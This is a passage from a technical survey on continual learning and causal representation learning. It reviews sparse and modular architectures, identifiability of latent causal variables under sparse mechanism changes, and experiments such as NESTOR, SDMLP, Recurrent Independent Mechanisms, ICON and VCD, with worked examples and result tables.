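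Chu, Pai and Ma (2026), in *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning*, divide the attention as well. In their model, NESTOR, each block of layers has eight columns, each with its own attention and experts. One router chooses the columns for a token, then a second router inside each column chooses the experts. A token uses three columns in the first block and more in later ones, up to all eight in the last.

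Three models were trained on new text from four domains (books, mathematics, code and German): NESTOR, a mixture of experts, and an ordinary dense model. The dense model had twice as many active weights as the others, which gave it a similar starting loss. All three improved by about the same amount on the new domains. Compared with the mixture of experts, NESTOR's loss on the original text rose 3% less and the dense model's rose 21% more.

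Most of the benefit therefore came from having experts, and separate attention added little. Replaying some of the original text helped far more. When replayed text made up a quarter of the training data, forgetting fell by about 70% in all three models, though the improvement on the new domains was about 6% smaller.

Chu and colleagues froze the routers during this training. This should help route old text to the same columns and experts when the model is given that text again, but does not guarantee it, because the layers that feed the routers kept changing.

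They also proved a much stronger result for a simplified one-layer model. Each example has a coarse label, such as "code" or "mathematics", and a fine label within it. The nested version gives each coarse label its own column. When it trains on new data with a single coarse label, the other columns receive no gradient, so it forgets nothing about the other labels. The ordinary version passes all examples through one shared map, so training on the new data changes the map for every label. It forgets more when the directions used by the old and new data overlap more.

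The theorem predicts no forgetting and the experiment found 3% less forgetting, a gap that is expected given their different setups. The theorem assumes that the model receives the correct labels and uses one column per example, whereas NESTOR learns its own routing, uses several columns per token and has some experts that all columns share. Chu and colleagues also note that freezing the ordinary version's shared map would prevent this forgetting without reducing the model's ability to represent the data.

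The theorem protects only the *other* labels. If new code follows different rules from the old code, the code column changes, and a model that returns to the old code has to relearn the old rules, just as the rain module has to relearn the summer.

### Sparse activity and overlapping storage

Using only a few parts of a network at a time does not by itself keep knowledge separate. Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (*Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, 2026) trained small networks with replay on a series of tasks, using examples generated from known features. Each task had its own features, and each example contained only a few of them. In two of the set-ups, the network had to represent 50 features with nine or five units.

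The fewer features each example contained, the more the network stored different features in overlapping directions. This saves space, because features that rarely occur together seldom get in each other's way. The researchers measured the strength of feature i by the length of its vector wᵢ in the network's activity, and its overlap with the others by

Sᵢ = Σⱼ (wⱼ · wᵢ / ‖wᵢ‖)²

where the sum runs over all the other features. A weak feature that shares a direction with a strong one scores high. If their lengths are 0.5 and 2 and the angle between them is 60 degrees, the weak feature has an overlap of 1 and the strong one an overlap of 0.06.

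Features faded most when they were weak and overlapped with others. Strong features lasted even when they overlapped. A few separate parameters might therefore help most with knowledge the network has only just learned. However, the study measured vector length instead of accuracy, and the exact form of the fitted relationship varied between runs, although its general direction did not.

### What isolation costs in lost reuse

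If each task has its own parameters, one task may not be able to use what another has learned. Xue and colleagues make this objection to SDMLP, a network that keeps only the K most active neurons in each layer on, so different tasks use mostly separate groups of neurons. SDMLP does not need to be told which task an input belongs to.

To address this, they extend distillation so that the new network must match both the old network's answers and the activity of its most frequently used neurons. The table shows final accuracy in percent for networks with 1,000 neurons per layer. CIFAR-100 was split into 50 sequential tasks, and the other two datasets into five each.

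| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDMLP, 10 active neurons | 63 | 29 | 53 |
| SDMLP, 1 active neuron | 70 | 25 | 69 |
| With distillation, 10 active neurons | 73 | 34 | 55 |
| With distillation, 1 active neuron | 74 | 35 | 74 |
| With distillation and EWC, 1 active neuron | 80 | 40 | 86 |
| EWC alone | 67 | 12 | 61 |

Stricter separation helped on the two short sequences and hurt on the long one, as the objection implies. With one active neuron, distillation added 10 points on CIFAR-100 and removed the disadvantage of strict separation. In a larger network with 10,000 neurons per layer, distillation raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 71% to 81% and reduced the average loss of accuracy on earlier tasks from 18.3 to 12.3 points.

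In Xue and colleagues' tests, the gain seems to come mostly from matching answers, though they attribute it to new connections between the groups of neurons. Accuracy was 81.7% when answer matching had 90% of the distillation weight and 79.0% when it had 10%. Choosing the most active neurons instead of using all of them added only 0.3 points. Distillation alone does not explain the results. On a harder test with 200 image classes, SDMLP scored 13.4% without distillation and 25.0% with it, while LwF, the distillation method described earlier, stayed below 8.5%.

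The experiment probably understates the drawbacks of isolation, because all tasks shared image features from a frozen, pretrained network, and the separate groups of neurons did not each have to learn them. The sparse network also trained slowly. Each task took 2,000 passes through its data, and several tasks had not reached their best accuracy after 200. If an old group of neurons did need retraining on a return to earlier data, it could take a long time.

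Like distillation, progressive networks and the module library of Veniat and colleagues answer the objection. They let later tasks use knowledge in frozen parameters without any forgetting, but learning later tasks never improves performance on earlier ones.

### Whether the modules match causal mechanisms

The methods described so far do not assign parameters according to causal mechanisms. Sparse memory chooses slots by how often the model reads them when processing text, and its ablation tests show that avoiding widely used slots is enough to reduce forgetting. Storing changed knowledge in separate parameters therefore explains these gains, even if those parameters don't match causal mechanisms.

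*Recurrent Independent Mechanisms* (Goyal, Lamb and colleagues, 2019) comes closer in aim to the causal proposal. It introduces a network of about six modules for data that arrive step by step, such as video. Each module has its own weights and running state. At every step, the modules compete to read the input, and only the winners update their states. The winners can then read a little information from the other modules.

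The modules specialized. In one task, the network saw a short string of characters, waited through 50 blank steps and then reproduced the string. A different set of modules was active during the wait. When the researchers extended the wait to 200 steps, the modular network still made no errors, while an LSTM, a standard recurrent network, failed badly.

Competition among the modules also helped. After learning to classify digits in 14 × 14 images, a network with four of its six modules active at each step scored 73.4% on 19 × 19 images. With all six active it scored 56.2%, and the better of two LSTMs scored 52.2%. On a set of Atari games, removing the competition lowered scores considerably, but the network still beat the LSTM, so separate modules gave some benefit even without competition.

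These tests change the data once and measure how well the network performs without retraining. Madan, Ke and colleagues (2021), in *Fast and Slow Learning of Recurrent Independent Mechanisms*, studied adaptation in a program that learned to carry out instructions in a simulated grid of rooms. The weights of the active modules changed quickly, over short stretches of experience, while the attention weights that select the modules changed slowly, over stretches four times as long. This could help when earlier data returns, because a stable selection rule keeps sending familiar situations to the same modules.

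The researchers trained three networks in an easy environment and tested them in harder ones without further training. In the hardest, a modular network whose modules learned fast and whose attention learned slowly succeeded 47% of the time. An LSTM, which has no modules, succeeded 19% of the time, and the modular network with a single learning speed succeeded 2% of the time. An LSTM also improved when some of its weights learned more slowly than others. The modular network did poorly when the attention learned fast and the modules slowly, and when the attention's learning rate was simply lowered.

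The test closest to a return to earlier data went in the opposite direction, towards easier environments. None of the three networks lost much performance, so the test showed no advantage for modules.

It is less clear what the modules represented. In one environment, module 5 was always active when the program was about to reach its goal, and module 2 when it neared a junction. Turning off active modules slowed the program, which needed 192 steps for 20 episodes with three active, 243 with two and 2,179 with one. The modules were useful, but they seem to correspond to situations rather than causal mechanisms.

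Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, could check the match directly, because they wrote the rules that generated their data. In the simplest case, an example contains two numbers and a label c, and the correct output is

y = α_c · x₁ + β_c · x₂

so every value of c has its own rule. These rules are alternative versions of one mechanism, P(y given x₁, x₂), like the summer and winter versions of the rain module. The researchers compared a single large network, a network with one module per rule that learned its own division of labour, and a network whose modules they assigned to the rules by hand.

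The self-organized modules did only slightly better than the single network. The hand-assigned modules did better still, by a small margin when there were few rules and a large one when there were many. Matching modules to rules therefore helps more than separation alone, but ordinary training does not reliably produce this match. In one example, one module was never active and another handled two rules.

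Mittal and colleagues used unlimited data and did not change the rules during training, so they did not measure forgetting. But a module that handles two rules could forget in the same way as an ordinary network, because both rules share its weights.

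## Attempts to learn causal variables from raw data

The models in the simulations received the causal variables directly. A learner that receives only pixels from a camera has to identify the variables before it can give each mechanism a module, and the argument for isolating changed mechanisms depends on identifying them correctly.

### Why a change in one mechanism affects every pixel

Suppose a camera films a street and the weather turns wetter. Only P(rain) has changed, but rain darkens the road, blurs the background and puts umbrellas in front of faces, so the distribution of almost every pixel changes. A model with one module per pixel would have to update nearly every module. Bengio and colleagues therefore do not expect changes to be sparse in raw observations, even if they are sparse in the causal variables.

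Two variables are enough to show the effect. Let the cause A have a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 4, and let the effect be B = 0.5 · A plus noise with variance 1. The learner sees neither A nor B. It sees two mixtures of them:

X = (A + B)/√2 and Y = (B − A)/√2

These are the original values rotated by 45 degrees. Now the mean of A moves from 0 to 4, and the mechanism that produces B from A stays the same. The table gives the excess loss, in nats, that this change causes in each module of a model trained on the old distribution.

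| Modules | Excess loss in the first module | Excess loss in the second module |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B given A | 2.0 | 0 |
| B, then A given B | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| X, then Y given X | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Y, then X given Y | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The total is 2.0 in every row because all four models describe the same joint distribution. Only the causal model has a module with no excess loss, so that module can stay unchanged. In a model built on X and Y, both modules have to change, whichever variable comes first.

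### One learned angle

In the same 2019 paper that proposed adaptation speed as a causal signal, Bengio and colleagues used it to undo a rotation of this kind. Their learner has an *encoder*, a function that turns raw observations into candidate variables. The encoder is a rotation by an angle φ:

U = cos φ · X − sin φ · Y
V = sin φ · X + cos φ · Y

At φ = 45° it recovers U = A and V = B. At φ = −45° it gives U = B and V = −A, which is just as good because the order and sign of the variables do not matter. At any other angle, U and V are mixtures of A and B.

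The data resembled the example above, except that B followed a randomly drawn curve of A instead of a straight line. The program repeated four steps 1,000 times:

1. Train one model that predicts V from U and another that predicts U from V, for 20 steps each, on data in which A has mean 0.
2. Draw a new mean for A between −4 and 4 and sample new data.
3. Let both models adapt for five steps and add up their losses.
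4. Adjust the angle φ, and the stored probability that U causes V, in the direction that would have lowered these losses.

In each episode, the program fitted the distribution of the first variable to the new data before counting any loss. The extra loss during adaptation therefore came from the second module, which predicts one variable from the other. In the straight-line example, the second module of the model that starts with U has an excess loss of 0.20 nats when φ is 0°, 0.10 at 15°, 0.05 at 25° and zero at 45°. The loss falls steadily as φ approaches the correct angle, so gradient descent can find that angle. In the experiment, the angle settled at a correct value and the learner also identified the causal direction.

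This test was very small. The learner knew there were two variables, and its encoder, which Bengio and colleagues describe as the simplest possible, had exactly the right form with a single number left to learn. They also changed only the cause. After a change to the effect, as in Le Priol and colleagues' simulations, the same signal could favor the wrong variables.

A rotation also rules out a shortcut open to a more flexible encoder. If an encoder halves every value, the values lie closer together and their probability density doubles. The loss then falls by ln 2, or 0.69 nats, per variable on every example, although the model has learned nothing. A flexible encoder therefore needs an extra constraint, such as reconstructing the original observations from its variables.

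### When the data determine the variables

A learner can optimize for adaptation speed, but this does not guarantee that it recovers the true variables. That guarantee is called *identifiability*. A model's latent variables are identifiable if any two models that fit the data perfectly must agree on them, except for harmless differences such as the variables' order or individual scales.

Data from a single distribution is often not enough to identify the causal variables. If A and B are independent and both normal with mean 0 and variance 1, every rotation of them has the same distribution, so no amount of data can show which rotation is the right one.

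Sparse changes can reveal the causal variables. Suppose one intervention raises the mean of A by 2 and another raises the mean of B by 2. Each intervention changes one variable, making two changes in total. If the variables are rotated by 30 degrees, the first intervention shifts the two new variables by 1.73 and 1, and the second shifts them by −1 and 1.73, making four changes. A learner that looks for the description with the fewest changes will reject the rotated variables. Perry and colleagues used the same principle to choose between causal graphs, but here it is used to choose the variables themselves.

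Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity*, prove a general version of this. Their main conditions, in plain words, are these:

- Each observation is a smooth and reversible function of the latent variables, plus noise, and this function never changes.
- The learner knows how many latent variables there are and which intervention, if any, each example comes from. It does not need to know which variables the intervention affected.
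- The latent variables may influence one another from one time step to the next, but not within the same step.
- The interventions affect the variables strongly enough and in sufficiently different ways.
- The learned model fits the data perfectly and has no more links between interventions and variables than the true one.

Under these conditions, the learned version of one variable can depend on a second variable only if every intervention that affects the first also affects the second. Suppose a video shows a tree, a robot and a ball, and the only intervention is a remote control that steers the robot. The learner will recover the robot's position without mixing in the other two, because the control does not directly affect the tree or the ball. The learned variables for the tree and the ball may still be mixtures of all three positions.

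The learner does not need interventions that affect only one variable at a time. If one intervention affects the tree and the robot, another the tree and the ball, and a third the robot and the ball, the learner can separate all three variables, because the set of interventions affecting one variable never contains the set affecting another.

Sparse influences over time can help in the same way, even without interventions. The learner can separate all the variables if each depends on its own past and no two influence each other. If the robot pushes the ball and also follows it, their positions may stay mixed.

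If the learned variables mix the robot with the ball, a heavier ball changes both of their modules, so the model has to relearn both. Partial separation is still useful, because the module for the tree is unaffected.

The conditions rule out influence within a time step, which excludes simple cases such as rain and umbrellas recorded on the same day, or A and B in the rotation experiment. Lachapelle and colleagues note that other studies allow such influence but require each intervention to affect a single variable. The learner also needs a context signal that identifies which intervention produced each example. The theorem does not cover how many examples the learner needs, and the accompanying experiments use synthetic data.

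### Distributions that arrive one at a time

Identifiability results usually assume that the learner can compare all the distributions at once. *Continual Learning of Nonlinear Independent Representations* (Sun, Ng and colleagues, 2024) studies a learner that receives them in sequence. Some latent variables change distribution from one stage to the next, and the others never do. All the latent variables are independent of each other within a stage, so the model contains no causal links between them.

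Let n be the number of variables that change. Sun and colleagues give two thresholds, provided the distributions differ enough:

- With n + 1 distributions, the learner can separate the changing variables from the rest as a group, but they may still be mixed with one another.
- With 2n + 1 distributions, it can separate each changing variable individually.

Finding n changing variables as a group takes n independent equations, and finding them individually takes 2n. One distribution serves as the reference, and each further one adds an equation about how the variables' probabilities changed. For four changing variables, the thresholds are therefore five distributions for the group and nine for the individual variables.

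A return to an earlier distribution does not count towards either threshold, because it gives the learner an equation it already has. More examples from A can improve the learner's estimates but cannot separate variables that the earlier distributions left mixed.

The encoder can also forget. Sun and colleagues point out that the learner cannot study each distribution separately and combine the results afterwards, because the evidence comes from comparing distributions. Training a separate network for each distribution, the safest form of parameter isolation, would prevent this comparison. They instead train one shared network and use stored examples from each distribution to limit forgetting through gradient episodic memory, a gradient-projection method closely related to A-GEM.

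This adds a source of error that the simulations with known variables did not have. All the modules depend on the encoder, so encoder drift harms them all. In the example with A and B, suppose both causal modules are still correct for the original distribution but the encoder has drifted by 20 degrees. The loss on the original distribution is then 0.29 nats too high, even though no mechanism or module has changed.

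Sun and colleagues tested their method on synthetic data with four or eight variables, of which two or four changed. They scored it by the correlation between each learned variable and the true one, where 1 is a perfect match. The protected learner did about as well as one trained on all the distributions together. With four changing variables, the score rose until the ninth distribution and then levelled off, as the theory predicts.

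Sequential learning even outperformed joint training in one case, where the second distribution changed only the first variable and the third changed only the other. Over three runs, the sequential learner scored 0.785 for the first variable, compared with 0.68 for joint training. Two distributions are enough to isolate a variable that changes alone, but three are too few to guarantee isolating each of two variables. A sequential learner can keep what it learned before the second variable began to change.

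The method requires the number of changing variables to be set in advance. When the true number was two, setting it to three lowered the score after nine distributions from 0.880 to 0.834, and setting it to four gave 0.868. Sun and colleagues also expect the gradient constraints to make the method hard to scale up. Their scores measure how well the learner finds the variables, so they do not show whether a learner with these variables recovers faster when it returns to earlier data.

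### Forgetting as an identifiability problem

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) apply identifiability to forgetting in *Understanding Catastrophic Interference*. They compare a model trained on the tasks up to a given point with one meant to handle all the tasks. Each model describes an image by its own latent variables, and forgetting on a task is defined as the difference in how well the two models fit its data. Their method, ICON, tries to find the latent variables that the models share and bring the two descriptions closer together.

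Their theorem assumes that both models map latent variables to images through smooth, reversible functions, and that the possible images are bounded. It also assumes that the two sets of latent values overlap, that each forms a connected region, and that values outside the overlap are not too far from it. Under these assumptions, the learner can recover the shared variables up to a reversible transformation. This transformation can mix all the variables together, so the theorem does not guarantee that the learner separates individual causal variables. The theorem also makes no use of sparse changes.

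The proof is also weaker than the conclusion suggests. It shows that each image comes from only one set of latent values, which already follows from assuming the function is reversible. Identifiability also requires that any two models that fit the data equally well agree.

ICON trains both models to fit the data and then adds a penalty on the difference between their latent variables. In a simulation with four tasks, the penalty cut the all-task model's average reconstruction error from 0.020 to 0.013, close to the 0.012 of the models trained on the tasks so far. Li and colleagues then tested ICON on two sets of photographs, each split into ten tasks of ten classes. The table shows average accuracy in percent for methods that all start from CLIP, a model pretrained to match images with text.

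| Method | ImageNet-100 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Continual-CLIP, which uses CLIP without further training | 83.99 | 78.65 |
| CLAP, the best earlier method | 87.76 | 86.13 |
| ICON without the matching penalty | 74.85 | 75.94 |
| ICON | 88.91 | 87.07 |

ICON beat CLAP by about one point on each dataset. The penalty was essential, since without it ICON scored lower than the pretrained model did before any training on the ten tasks. With the penalty, ICON beat that baseline by 5 points on one dataset and 8 on the other, so most of the final accuracy was available before training on the tasks.

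In theory, ICON needs data from all the tasks at once, because the formula for training its all-task model averages over every task. In the experiments, the tasks arrived in sequence and ICON replayed stored images, 2,000 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet-100. It also used the names of the classes in all ten tasks during training. The results are therefore evidence for replay combined with an added penalty, and do not test whether knowing the causal variables reduces forgetting.

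### Adaptation with learned variables

A direct test of the proposal would train one model with learned causal variables and one without, move both to a new distribution, then return them to the original distribution and count the examples each needs to recover. The following experiments do only part of this, moving the learner to a new setting without returning it to the original.

*Systematic Evaluation of Causal Discovery in Visual Model Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ke, Didolkar and colleagues, 2021) introduces two simulated worlds that a learner sees only as images. In one, heavier blocks can push lighter ones. In the other, changing the colour of one object can change the colours of others, according to a causal graph that the researchers choose. The paper compares models with one undivided representation, graph neural networks that represent each object separately, and modular networks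 that also learn directed rules between objects.

The modular networks performed best as the causal graphs grew. The graph networks clearly beat the undivided models when objects interacted only in pairs, but had trouble with long chains of causes and effects. The tests covered predicting the results of interventions, transfer to similar worlds without retraining, and choosing actions to reach a target arrangement. Models that predicted well did not always choose actions well. These results support representing objects separately, but the tests did not measure relearning.

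*Variational Causal Dynamics* (Lei, Schölkopf and Posner, 2022) came closest to the proposal. Its model, VCD, learns latent variables from images and predicts how they will change after an action. Each variable has its own small network, which takes as input only that variable's inferred causes. For each training environment, a set of switches determines whether each variable uses a shared mechanism or one specific to that environment. Training penalizes the number of causal links and the number of environment-specific mechanisms, which favors explaining a new environment with few changes.

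In a new environment, VCD identifies which mechanisms have changed and relearns only those. Lei and colleagues report that it adapts efficiently from few observations in simulated environments. They assume that the causal graph stays the same, that variables do not affect each other within a time step, and that the relation between the variables and the images never changes.

VCD would also suit a return to an earlier environment, because it keeps the environment-specific versions of mechanisms alongside the shared ones. The learner would only have to set the switches correctly. The stored versions play the same role as the stored copy of the summer rain module in the first example. However, VCD learns them from all the training environments together, so it avoids the problem that Sun and colleagues had to solve.

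Lopez, Tagasovska and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Causal Representations of Single Cells via Sparse Mechanism Shift Modeling*, tested adaptation on real data from biology. In their experiments, researchers had switched genes on or off in individual cells and measured the activity of thousands of other genes. The model treats each such perturbation as an intervention on a few unobserved biological processes. Lopez and colleagues compared five versions of a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses each example into a few latent variables and reconstructs it:

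- a plain VAE, which ignores the perturbations;
- β-VAE, a common variant that also ignores them but holds its latent variables closer to a fixed, simple distribution;
- iVAE, which knows which perturbation each cell received;
- sVAE, an earlier method by Lachapelle and colleagues, which also assumes that each perturbation affects few latent variables;
- sVAE+, their own version of sVAE, which needs less tuning.

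They left some perturbations out of training. To adapt to one of these, every model kept its decoder, which turns latent variables into gene activity, fixed and refitted only the distribution of its latent variables. The table gives the loss on the new perturbations after adaptation and, for simulated cells, the correlation between the learned and true variables.

| Method | Simulated cells: correlation with true variables | Simulated cells: loss | Real cells: loss |
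|---|---|---|---|
| Plain VAE | 0.46 | 327.1 | 776.3 |
| β-VAE | 0.48 | 392.7 | 777.2 |
| iVAE | 0.47 | 323.3 | 777.9 |
| sVAE | 0.72 | 318.3 | 776.0 |
| sVAE+ | 0.88 | 315.4 | 775.3 |

In simulation, the models that assumed sparse changes identified the true variables much better and adapted better. On the real cells, the best of them beat the plain VAE by less than one unit, although the difference was larger than the variation between runs. Using the perturbation information without assuming sparse changes gave worse results than not using it. On a second set of real cells, sVAE+ had the lowest loss in most tests, each of which left out a whole biological pathway.

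Since the plain VAE also kept its decoder fixed and refitted only a small part, most of its success on real cells must come from isolating that part. Correct variables added little. Lopez and colleagues suggest this may be because a perturbation can set off indirect effects in other pathways during the hours or days before measurement, so the change may no longer be sparse. They also found that the advantage shrinks when perturbations have small effects or reach only a few latent variables.

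Lachapelle and colleagues cite both this study and the work on VCD as evidence that models with sparse mechanisms adapt faster. However, the cell experiments measured how well each model fitted after adapting and did not compare how many cells each needed.

*Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests reinforcement learning from images on a car-racing game and a swinging pendulum, whose dynamics stay the same while the images gain visual distractions. Its method keeps the features that describe the content of the scene and retunes the rest. The paper compares this with no adaptation, retraining all the weights, and retraining only the encoder. Few-shot adaptation clearly beat no adaptation, but ordinary retraining would be expected to as well. Adaptation was fixed in advance at 10,000 steps for the car and 8,000 for the pendulum, so the test does not show how many steps each method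 needs.

The identifiability results above also do not cover this kind of change, because they require the relation between variables and images to stay fixed. Here the mechanisms are still correct, but the encoder has to change.

*I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) trained models on video of three types of robot arm and tested them on two other types with all weights frozen, so the models could not adapt. The models had to predict up to 20 steps ahead from the robot's actions. The model designed to learn the effects of actions transferred better than the alternatives, which all used the same encoder design. A model that needs no retraining on a new robot would have less to relearn, but forgetting can't occur while its weights are frozen.

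Causal methods may add little when pretrained features are already strong. Kostin and colleagues also tested their adaptation method on photographs taken inside a laboratory light tunnel, using training data from three camera settings to predict the brightness of the lamps. Three algorithms built candidate predictors from the features of a frozen CLIP model, and all three produced nearly the same predictor. Kostin and colleagues attribute this to the small variety of settings and to the richness of the pretrained features, which let one predictor fit all three settings without identifying the stable causes. When the candidates are nearly identical, choosing among them cannot make adaptation much more efficient.
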